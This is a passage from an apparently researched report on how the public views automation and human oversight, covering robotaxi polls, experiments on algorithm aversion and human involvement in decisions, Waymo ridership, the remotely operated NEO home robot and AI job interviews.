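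The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is more useful here because it compares levels of automation. It draws on an annual probability survey of licensed drivers aged 16 and over who were at least somewhat familiar with automation. Over those six years, their preferences shifted towards assistive technology such as Level 2, in which the human still drives. They trusted it more and had fewer concerns about it, but they became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars.

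Drivers increasingly preferred an arrangement that kept them driving their cars. They did not turn against automation in general, since they grew more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. A train runs on a fixed track, and its passengers never expected to steer it.

Gallup's results were similar. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports on a poll from 1 to 16 October 2025 in which 31 per cent of people expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19 per cent in 2018. The share who would own or lease one remained at 19 per cent, while the share who thought fully driverless vehicles would be the safest option on US roads fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The Miami Herald adds that 73 per cent preferred a car they would drive themselves.

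Recent polls on riding in driverless vehicles give very different levels of acceptance, mostly because they ask about different things. AAA asked about choosing a robotaxi, as Kelley Blue Book reported, while Marist Poll asked about trying a self-driving taxi. Pew asked about comfort (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), as did Batur and Pendyala in *America meets the self-driving car*, a research brief from Arizona State University.

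| Source | Date | US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley Blue Book (AAA) | January 2025 | 888 | Choosing to ride in a robotaxi | 53% would not |
| Marist Poll | 17–21 July 2025 | 1,542 | Trying a self-driving taxi | 45% likely, 56% unlikely |
| Bishop (Pew) | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | 8,567 | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% comfortable |

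Marist found that 45 per cent of people would try a robotaxi, while Pew found that 23 per cent would feel comfortable in one. These are different questions, and people often try things that make them nervous, so the figures don't show that acceptance halved within seven months.

Attitudes differed widely by sex and age. In Marist's poll, 58 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women said they would take a self-driving taxi. Of those aged 60 and over, 51 per cent said they were not likely at all to try one, compared with 13 per cent of those under 30.

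### Where the robotaxis already are

If unfamiliarity explains much of the reluctance, people in cities with robotaxis should be more accepting. In January 2026, Kothari reported such a comparison in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, using a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers inside and outside Waymo's service areas. The survey was part of the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market-research series.

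| | In Waymo's areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Think robotaxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
| Would let their children ride in one | 30% | 12% |
| Women more worried about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by human drivers | 56% | 69% |

The last row shows that some passengers see the human driver as the hazard and were glad to be rid of him or her. Employing a standby driver would bring that hazard back for them.

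Opinion differs widely between places, but Waymo didn't choose its cities at random. Marist found that 31 per cent of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14 per cent in suburbs and 9 per cent in rural areas. Some of the difference between places would therefore exist even if nobody had seen a robotaxi. FOX 4's *Poll* reported a Texas survey by the safety group SAVE-US, in which 36 per cent of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston. Austin had Waymo service by January 2026, but it may also have more people who like new technology.

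Following one city over time avoids that problem. In San Francisco, net support for autonomous vehicles (the share in favour minus the share against) rose from −7 points in September 2023 to +38 in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support*. GrowSF is a local political group and ran the poll itself, but a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit, also found a favourable balance. In that poll, 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing and 18 per cent reacted negatively, though 39 per cent had mixed feelings. Opinion in Denver was much closer to the national polls while the city waited for Waymo's driverless service. In Axios' *Poll* (2026), published in August, 58 per cent of Denver voters said they were unlikely to ride and 32 per cent said they were likely to.

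Exposure probably makes people more accepting, though by less than the raw differences between cities suggest. Greater acceptance doesn't necessarily mean they stop wanting a human role.

### Riders who still want to take control

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. According to Batur and Pendyala, 72 per cent of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40 per cent of past riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had never ridden. Nervous people are less likely to take a ride, so neither comparison measures the effect of a ride on a person's opinion.

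It is also somewhat unclear who the riders are. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10 per cent of Americans had ridden in a driverless car. A few months later the figure was 5 per cent in Pew's survey and 7 per cent in Batur and Pendyala's. The true share can hardly have fallen by half. Some people may have counted a trip in an ordinary car with driver assistance, and some samples may have included more enthusiasts than others.

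Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving vehicle if something went wrong. Those who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this as those who hadn't, although they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. As in 2017, respondents combined confidence in the technology with a wish to be able to override it.

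Wanting the option of manual control differs from supporting a standby driver, because passengers who can take over are still free to read or sleep, while a standby driver must stay on duty. It is also easy to agree with such a statement. Batur and Pendyala asked how far people agreed that they wanted manual control, but did not ask whether they would refuse a vehicle without it. Many of the riders had presumably just taken a trip without it.

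An undated YouGov poll of 1,002 US adults came closer to a real choice by asking which taxi they would pick if price and convenience were equal. In response, 78 per cent said they would pick one with a human driver over a driverless one. But the human in that question does all the driving, so the result doesn't show how many would accept a robotaxi supervised by a person.

For some people no safeguard of that kind would be enough. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 2,081 people in March 2026 and found that 53 per cent were unwilling to use a robotaxi, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* reports that 42 per cent would still refuse if assured that the vehicles were 100 per cent safe. Some of them probably didn't believe the assurance, and a standby driver might persuade them. Others may like driving or object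 to drivers losing their jobs, and a standby driver added for safety would do little to change their minds.

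## Experiments that vary the human role

Experiments that randomly vary the human role mostly find that human involvement makes automated decisions somewhat more acceptable, though people often give more weight to accuracy or price.

Much of this work grew out of a dispute about algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented it in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite. In one of their experiments, 88 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendation to a person's. The findings may conflict because experiments differ in who makes the final decision.

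The experiments also differ in who oversees the machine. In some, participants can correct it themselves, like a car owner in the driver's seat. In others, an official or employer corrects it, which is closer to the position of someone whose robot is monitored by a stranger or whose job application is read by a manager.

### When users can correct the algorithm themselves

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people use an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its answers. Their 292 participants, with an average age of 24, came from a subject pool in Zurich, and just over half were students at the technical university ETH. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They could earn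 up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, on top of a 5-franc fee.

Each participant made 20 predictions in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They also picked estimates that never differed by more than 2 percentiles between the sources, so the two options were nearly identical apart from their labels.

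The experiment randomly assigned 108 people to a group that had to submit the estimates unchanged. The other 184 could adjust them as much as they liked.

Participants who could change nothing chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, so there was little aversion to overcome. Being able to adjust the estimates raised this by 7 percentage points, to about 73 per cent. If adjustment made no real difference, a gap that large would appear in only about one experiment in a hundred. The increase equals about a fifth of the choices that would otherwise have gone to the human source (7 out of 34). Participants who could adjust the estimates also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 instead of 41.

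A 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who invented the maths-test task, found an effect in the same direction. People chose between the algorithm and their own unaided judgment, and were more willing to use the algorithm when they could correct it, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova replaced the option of using one's own judgment with another person's estimate, because people tend to trust their own judgment over anyone's advice. Their comparison is therefore a better test of what people think of algorithms.

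People who could adjust the estimates also knew that they would get their chosen source only 60 per cent of the time, whereas the other group always got theirs. This difference probably didn't favour the algorithm, but those who could adjust the estimates may have given their choice less thought because it counted for less.

#### What the adjustments did to accuracy

Letting participants adjust the estimates made the submitted predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged estimates as zero. Since the average error rose by only 0.6 percentiles, the helpful and harmful changes must have nearly cancelled out.

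Participants did no better with the estimates that most needed correcting. Sele and Chugunova counted an estimate as a large error if it was in the worst quarter, at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of these estimates and 64 per cent of the rest. When they made an adjustment, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the other estimates by 11.3. The pattern was the same whether the estimate came from the model or from a person, although participants generally made slightly smaller changes to the model's estimates.

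Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake". This is a little harsh, because participants saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether a prediction had been right. The largest errors presumably concerned students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants could not have identified those students from the information on the screen. A standby driver who sees a lorry that the sensors have missed is much better placed to correct the machine. The result is strong evidence only against expecting a person to improve on a machine's decisions when given the same data. A machine's advice may also mislead people who have to judge a case, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* when they gave participants incorrect advice.

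None of this reduced support for oversight. Participants rated how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was 75, and more than 30 per cent chose 100. Participants had a favourable view of algorithms in general, and many had just spent 20 rounds failing to improve an algorithm's predictions.

#### When the final say matters

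*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 210 people, that compared how much people value having the final say with how much they value a better result. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, either to invest money or to find them a date. Each adviser was randomly assigned either to leave the final decision to the participant or to carry out its own decision automatically. For investments, each adviser also promised a return of 21 or 3 per cent, and for dates, a match that was 95 or 75 per cent accurate.

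Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how far each feature moved the average answer towards the algorithm.

| Decision | Algorithm leaves the user the final say | Algorithm promises the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | +0.50 | +2.40 |
| Investing £1 supplied by the researchers | No significant effect | +2.04 |
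| Choosing a date, imagined | +1.70 | +1.30 |

Investors cared little about having the final say, but people looking for a date valued it more than accuracy. Part of this contrast comes from the sevenfold difference in profit, which would outweigh most things. The second experiment used only a small amount of real money, and the participants had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the dating result suggests that people care more about control when a decision is personal and has no agreed measure of success. Choosing a carer for a parent probably fits that description better than buying shares does.

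### When an official or employer does the overseeing

The Max Planck researchers Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much work the human does. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about three public decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each person saw one of four arrangements, applied to all three decisions:

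- **Human alone:** an official or board analyses the case and decides.
- **High involvement:** an algorithm analyses the case, the human always does so as well, and the human decides.
- **Low involvement:** the human usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses the case, but keeps the power to decide.
- **Machine alone:** the algorithm decides and nobody can override it.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, then how accurate they expected the underlying assessment to be.

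| Arrangement | Police searches | School places | Refugee placement | Average fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| High involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

High human involvement scored 0.56 points more than the machine alone. That is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, so the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. Low involvement added only 0.20 points, about a third as much. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having a human work through every case, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out saves the organisation very little labour.

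Even the machine alone scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. But 63 per cent of the sample were men, nearly four in five had a degree, and all of them did paid tasks online. Women gave lower fairness ratings than men, so a more representative sample would probably have given lower ratings overall. The machine-alone version also removed both the human's analysis and the power to override, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the ratings.

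*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports an online split-ballot experiment from Hungary on topics closer to Pew's. The 2,100 participants read about hypothetical decisions about hiring, transport, medical diagnosis and financial investment. One random group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other read about automated decisions using AI. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every domain except investment.

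The exception fits the results of Schaap and colleagues, whose investors had no clear preference between a human expert and an algorithm. Hungarians who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality were less averse to automation. The Hungarian study compared human involvement with automation, not different amounts of oversight. It therefore supports the idea that people want a human involved in hiring and transport, but does not show whether a remote monitor or a brief interview would satisfy them.

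*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examined decisions about employment and unemployment in the United States. Respondents judged an algorithm more harshly than a human who had made the same decision. They were more likely to see the algorithm as error-prone and opaque, but not consistently more likely to see it as biased. White respondents marked algorithms down more than minority respondents did for fairness, accuracy and transparency.

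### What people would trade for a human

Vignettes about oversight usually leave out the cost of the human. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment that included it, conducted with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents saw five pairs of systems for processing work visas and picked the one they preferred from each pair. They then did the same for parking permits. The systems varied at random in human involvement, accuracy, cost and several other features.

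| Change to the visa system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 points |
| Algorithm is right 90% of the time instead of 80% | +8 points |
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 points |
| Humans make 50% of the decision instead of none | +3 points |
| Details of the algorithm are not available | −3 points |
| A private company develops it instead of the Home Office | −5 points |
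| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 points |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 points |
| Each application costs £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 points |

#### How to read the 4 points

People choose visa systems in which humans make three quarters of the decision more often than fully automated ones, by an estimated 4 percentage points (published as 0.04). If they choose fully automated systems 48 per cent of the time, for example, they choose the others 52 per cent of the time. The estimate is called an average marginal component effect because it averages over the systems' other features. Its standard error is about 1 point, so the true difference probably lies between 2 and 6 points.

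Nearly everyone might have a faint preference for a human, or a small group might insist on one while another small group tries to avoid officials, so the result doesn't mean that 4 per cent of people want a human involved. Some of the variation followed people's habits. Among those who preferred dealing with staff to using an app, support for visa systems rose from 47 per cent with no human involvement to 54 per cent with the most. Keen app users showed no such pattern.

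The estimates also can't be ranked without looking at the size of each change. Going from 80 to 99 per cent accuracy cuts mistakes from 20 in 100 to 1 in 100, and the highest price was a hundred times the lowest. Human involvement would have looked more important if the range of prices had been smaller. The levels of human involvement were also rather vague, since it isn't obvious what it means for a computer to make 25 per cent of a decision. Even in the fully automated version, an administrator "processes the application". Respondents therefore never saw a system with no person in it, and the 4 points may understate how much they value having one.

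These problems don't affect the right of appeal, which a system either has or lacks. Removing it lowered support for a visa system about twice as much as the largest amount of human involvement raised it. The gap was wider for parking permits, where the right of appeal changed support by 11 or 12 points and human involvement changed it by 4 at most.

#### Price, stakes and defaults

Price and accuracy also mattered most to respondents in an American survey of about 4,000 people. Two law professors, Bambauer and Risch, summarise it in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* Each respondent considered one of four decisions: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. Respondents started with a randomly assigned human or algorithm as the decision-maker, learned the cost, speed and accuracy of each, and could then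 switch.

Overall, 52 per cent chose the algorithm. When it offered a better price, 61 per cent chose it, compared with 43 per cent when the price was the same. When one option made many errors and the other made few, 74 per cent chose the more accurate one, whichever it was.

Bambauer and Risch found that 56 per cent of participants wanted a human to decide on a traffic fine, while 56 per cent wanted an algorithm to award a coffee gift card and 58 per cent wanted one to decide on a bank loan. They conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise, but a loan matters far more than a gift card, and participants were no more likely to want a human for it. Perhaps people want a human when they might be punished and have something to explain, and care less when they are applying for a benefit.

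Respondents also tended to keep the option they were first assigned. Of those assigned to the algorithm, 62 per cent stayed with it, and 58 per cent of those assigned to a human stayed with the human. A company that makes driverless service the default might therefore meet less resistance than one that asks customers to request it.

This survey is of limited use for understanding views on oversight, because respondents had to choose between a human and an algorithm, with no option for an algorithm checked by a person.

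### Why a human role reassures people

People might want a human involved because they expect fewer mistakes, want control, find it degrading to be judged by a machine, or think somebody should answer for the result. The experiments make some of these explanations more plausible than others, but they don't settle which are correct.

#### Expected accuracy

In the survey reported by Brookings, 65 per cent of people chose the human over the algorithm when they knew nothing about the accuracy of either. When they learned that the two were equally accurate, they split about evenly. Much of the preference for a human apparently came from assuming that the algorithm would be less accurate.

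Expected accuracy doesn't explain why people dislike a machine deciding alone. In the ratings collected by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, adding an algorithm to a hard-working official raised expected accuracy by 0.30 points and fairness by 0.31. Accuracy could explain that gain in fairness if each extra point of accuracy raised fairness by about one point. Replacing the official with a machine lowered fairness by 0.25 points but expected accuracy by only 0.07, which could be chance. Accuracy could explain that drop in fairness only if each point of accuracy changed fairness by more than three points, which is hardly believable.

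Their formal analysis splits the effect of each arrangement in the same way:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on expected accuracy × effect of expected accuracy on fairness)

Beliefs about accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the effect of high human involvement compared with a human alone, but for no significant part of the effect of the machine alone. The researchers randomised the arrangement but not these beliefs, which weakens the analysis. Participants also rated fairness first, and calling a procedure fair may have inclined them to call it accurate too.

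The permit experiment can also test whether people valued the human as a check on mistakes. If so, they should have valued human involvement more when the algorithm was wrong 20 per cent of the time than when it was wrong 1 per cent of the time. Horvath and colleagues found no reliable sign of this in any of their tasks. For visas, the benefit of the highest human involvement was 2 points smaller with the more accurate algorithm, as expected, but the difference was well within the margin of error. For parking permits, the benefit was either the same or larger.

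Respondents may not have thought about how the features worked together. But if people generally judge oversight this way, a company can't count on a human supervisor to offset public concern about a poor safety record.

#### Control

People clearly value control that they can exercise themselves. This is a good explanation for the extra 7 points in Sele and Chugunova, since the only human added was the participant. But people want control over humans about as much as over machines. In the dating experiment by Schaap and colleagues, getting the final say made an algorithm 1.70 points more attractive and a human matchmaker 1.69 points.

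Letting users decide also did not remove the slight preference for the human matchmaker. On a scale of 1 to 7, where answers below 4 meant a preference for the human, the average was 3.10 when both advisers left the decision to the user and 3.11 when neither did. People apparently wanted to decide for themselves and, separately, slightly preferred a human adviser.

This explanation also can't account for any reassurance that robotaxi passengers and job applicants get from a human role, because a company's standby driver or interviewer gives them no control.

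#### Dignity

Legal scholars and psychologists often argue that processing a person as a mere data point violates their dignity. This could explain why people rated the machine alone lower even though they expected it to be almost as accurate as an official. But none of these experiments measured whether people felt degraded, so the explanation is plausible mainly because expected accuracy doesn't fully account for the lower ratings.

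Some of the evidence fits poorly with an explanation based on dignity. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure used for a decision that affected them personally, and whether they would want it used for the public. The answers didn't seem to differ, though one might expect people to guard their own dignity more closely than other people's. Participants also thought a procedure with low human involvement was about as fair as a human deciding alone, although it left most cases without any human analysis.

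#### Someone to hold responsible

That last result fits better with the idea that people want someone to be responsible. Under low involvement, the official seldom studied a case but could always overrule the algorithm, so there was somebody to blame. The importance of appeals in the permit experiment is also consistent with this idea, although people may value appeals because they can correct mistakes.

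The evidence on lawsuits supports this explanation less well. Treyger and colleagues found that respondents were no less willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a human's, and if anything were slightly more willing. If people thought nobody answered for an algorithm's decisions, they might see little point in challenging them. These respondents seem to have assumed that somebody, perhaps the employer, was responsible either way.

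A sharper test would compare two officials: one who signs every decision without reading the file and accepts liability for it, and one who reads every file but cannot change the result. If people preferred the official who signs, responsibility would probably matter more to them than personal attention.

#### Humans whom people don't trust

All four explanations depend on people thinking reasonably well of the human. In the police scenario, a human officer deciding alone scored 4.51 for fairness and the machine 4.50, while in the other two scenarios the human had a clearer lead. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may have lowered trust in officers. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to traffic police after seeing a picture that implied the local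 force had few Black officers.

The pattern was weaker for parking permits. When the council had little discretion, human involvement helped most at its highest level, but even then it added only 3 points. When officials had wide discretion to judge an applicant's needs, a little human involvement added 4 points and more of it added only 1. Horvath and colleagues interpret this as a wish to limit the human's part, although the differences are small and might be due to chance. Officials with discretion can make exceptions for people with unusual needs, but they can also use it to favour friends.

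## What riders, households and job applicants do

In 2017, 87 per cent of Americans favoured requiring driverless vehicles to carry someone who could take control. Americans now take hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. These facts are compatible because the passengers are a small and unusual group, as are the people who order a household robot or agree to a job interview with a computer. Their behaviour is good evidence of acceptance only if they had a reasonable alternative, and even then only of their own acceptance.

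### Robotaxi passengers

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, takes the figure from the state regulator's data and puts the increase since September 2025 at 50 per cent. Nationally, Waymo itself reported 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities in March 2026, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By 1 September it served 13 metropolitan areas, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

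The ride counts above cover only Waymo's customers, because other operators were at an earlier stage in the United States. According to Liberal.gr, by March Tesla had started a service in Austin, while Avride, Motional and Zoox were still planning to charge for rides. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide had paying customers, but not in America. Waymo is itself small compared with Uber, which completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times Waymo's rate of paid rides in March.

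Waymo's passengers live in or visit the places it serves, and they could usually have called an ordinary taxi, taken a bus or driven instead. Each ride is therefore a real choice of a car without a standby driver. But ride counts can include the same person many times, since someone who commutes by Waymo takes ten rides a week. Even if every ride in September had carried one passenger and nobody had ridden twice in a week, the passengers in any one week would have been less than 1 per cent of California's roughly 39 million inhabitants.

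Ridership also depends on things that have little to do with opinions of automation. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and then restored them gradually. Its Californian rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose by 24 per cent in September. The rise more likely came from the service becoming more useful than from people becoming that much more accepting of driverless cars in a month.

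Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but rides fell by 3 per cent, and 47.9 per cent of the miles had no passenger aboard. A shortage of cars therefore probably didn't hold ridership back. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though Waymo may also have been preparing for new areas or recovering from the freeway pause.

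#### When the attendant leaves

Some services began with an attendant in the car. Waymo used safety drivers when it first carried members of the public around Phoenix in 2017, and in October 2020 it opened the service there to everyone, with no safety drivers. Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel, and later began to remove these employees from the cars.

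People kept riding with Waymo after it removed the attendants, but that doesn't measure how much the attendants had mattered to them. A company that removes attendants tends to add cars and admit more customers at about the same time, so ridership can grow even if some people stop riding. The first passengers had also signed up to try something new, so they were the people least likely to mind the change. A fair test would offer the same trip at the same price with or without an attendant and record which people chose.

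Nor have the passengers given up human help altogether. Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 times for every 100 rides. Many of those cars were empty. The rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles and the average ride was 4.25 miles long, so if cars need help as often with a passenger as without one, it happens during about 2 rides in 100:

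4.25 × 4.9 / 1,000 ≈ 0.021

Passengers have accepted cars with no standby driver, but every service offered to them has had remote staff. Many passengers may not know these staff exist, in which case the staff can't be what reassures them.

#### People outside the car

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers did not choose to share the road with driverless cars, and their exposure depends on how far the cars drive. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and were empty for almost half of that distance.

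Ride counts don't measure objections among non-riders, because someone who refuses to get into a robotaxi looks the same in the figures as someone who had no reason to travel that day. Complaints about Waymo rose in the third quarter, according to Hubbard, but only a small minority of people ever complain about anything, so complaints are a poor measure of how many object. Learning what non-riders think requires asking them, and most of those polled are still uncomfortable with the idea of riding.

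### A household robot with a remote operator

The nearest real counterpart to Pew's monitored robot caregiver is NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X Technologies, a Californian company with Norwegian roots. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. The company sells it as a housekeeper rather than a carer, and opened pre-orders in late October 2025 at $20,000 or $499 a month.

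NEO is supposed to work on its own by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely, according to the company's website as quoted by The NESS (2025), a sceptics' group. Bernt Børnich, the founder of 1X, admitted that operators would do most of the work at first, as The Jerusalem Post reported. When *The Wall Street Journal* tested the robot, a remote operator controlled it during every task, as DroneXL (2025) reported. Even then, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the robot from November 2026.

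A year later there was still little uptake to study. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* found that 1X was taking pre-orders in October 2026, with the first American deliveries due that year and other countries to follow from 2027. A pre-order required a refundable deposit of $200, 1 per cent of the price, so it is closer to a survey answer than to a purchase. People who pre-order can presumably afford a human cleaner instead, and many will be enthusiasts. Their circumstances are very different from those of the older person in Pew's scenario, whose alternative was assisted living.

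Buyers who want a robot that works without human help may have to wait. Figure, a competitor, reported in September 2026 that its robots had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes without direct human intervention, completing 56 per cent of the trials. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot is not yet a consumer product.

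#### What the operator can see

NEO's operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about an adult's eye level. According to SMARTmania, operators are 1X employees working in the United States, and they can connect only after the owner schedules a session and lets them in by voice or phone. The company promises several other protections, but none of them is complete.

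| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each session | Keeps the operator out at other times | Guests and relatives may not have agreed |
| Coloured lights on the robot's head | Show that a person is in control | People must know what the colour means |
| Blurring | Hides people from the operator | Letters, medicines and dirty dishes stay visible |
| No-go zones | Keep the robot out of a bedroom or bathroom | The robot can't clean there either |
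| Opting out of data sharing | Keeps the household out of the robot's training data | The operator still sees the home during a session |

Accounts differ on the no-go zones. SMARTmania describes them as places the robot never enters, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as off limits only when someone is operating the robot remotely, which would let the robot clean the bathroom on its own once it had learned how.

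The company also wants people to watch because every session helps train the robot. Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a better robot, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Pew's respondents imagined an operator who was there to protect the older person, so a household might reasonably feel differently about NEO's operator, who is there to do the housework and collect data.

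#### How people responded

Much of the reaction to Neo concerned its human operators rather than the robot. The Express Tribune's *£15k humanoid robot cleaner Neo sparks privacy fears with ‘expert mode’ feature* describes widespread unease about them. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the lawyer Kathleen McGee advises buyers to be very clear about how the company uses and shares their data. The same article quotes a Reddit user who imagined police taking a warrant to 1X and having an operator search a home while its owner was out shopping. The NESS asked why anyone would let a random operator into their home, and whether Neo was just an expensive domestic helper. Børnich conceded that a security breach is always possible.

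These critics' objections show what people dislike once the remote human is a particular employee with a headset, but few of the critics were likely customers, so we can't tell from them how many buyers would be put off. In a 2017 Pew survey, 20 per cent of people felt worse about a robot caregiver if it had a camera and an operator, but Pew didn't tell them who the operator worked for, what the operator could see or whether anyone could shut the operator out.

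The operator in Pew's scenario could monitor the home at all times, whereas NEO's operator connects by appointment. An operator who connects in the afternoon to fold laundry won't see an older resident fall that night. NEO's privacy controls all restrict when or what the operator can see, so they would also reduce how many emergencies an operator could notice.

Owners can operate the NEO robot themselves from anywhere, using the app and a virtual-reality headset, so a daughter could look in on her father. This might suit families better than having a stranger operate it, and it would answer the objection that care is a job for relatives. But if the daughter bought the robot and controls the app, she, rather than her father, approves the sessions in which he is on camera.

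#### Older people

The Robot Report, a trade publication, has proposed that 1X sell remote work as its product, with distant workers operating robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. It adds that the company would have to be open about when a person is in control. This business proposal is not evidence that residents would accept the arrangement.

Research on care robots in general is more encouraging than the reaction to NEO. Market Business News cites a 2025 systematic review in *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots for older people. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. But the robots in such studies offer anything from companionship to physical help, and a benefit from a companion robot is not evidence in favour of a remote monitor. A test of remote monitoring would give some households a monitored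 robot and others the same robot without monitoring, then compare how many kept using it. Until someone runs that test, there is no behavioural data to compare with Pew's 48 per cent, which measures only how people feel.

### Job applicants and the AI interviewer

The evidence on hiring is much better, because researchers have been able to randomise what real applicants experience. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

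The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. The AI disclosed at the start that it was artificial and told applicants that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. The roles in the Philippines were the reverse of those in Pew's hiring question, in which a program chose the candidates and people interviewed them. Earlier in the process, the firm used an algorithm to reject online applicants who had supplied too little detail, and applicants could not choose a human at that stage.

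#### Who chose the AI

Among applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78 per cent picked the AI, including 82 per cent of those who applied online and 69 per cent of those who walked into a recruitment site. The way the firm asked may have contributed to this gap. At the sites, a human recruiter asked applicants to choose, whereas online applicants who didn't respond to the invitation got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to who asked.

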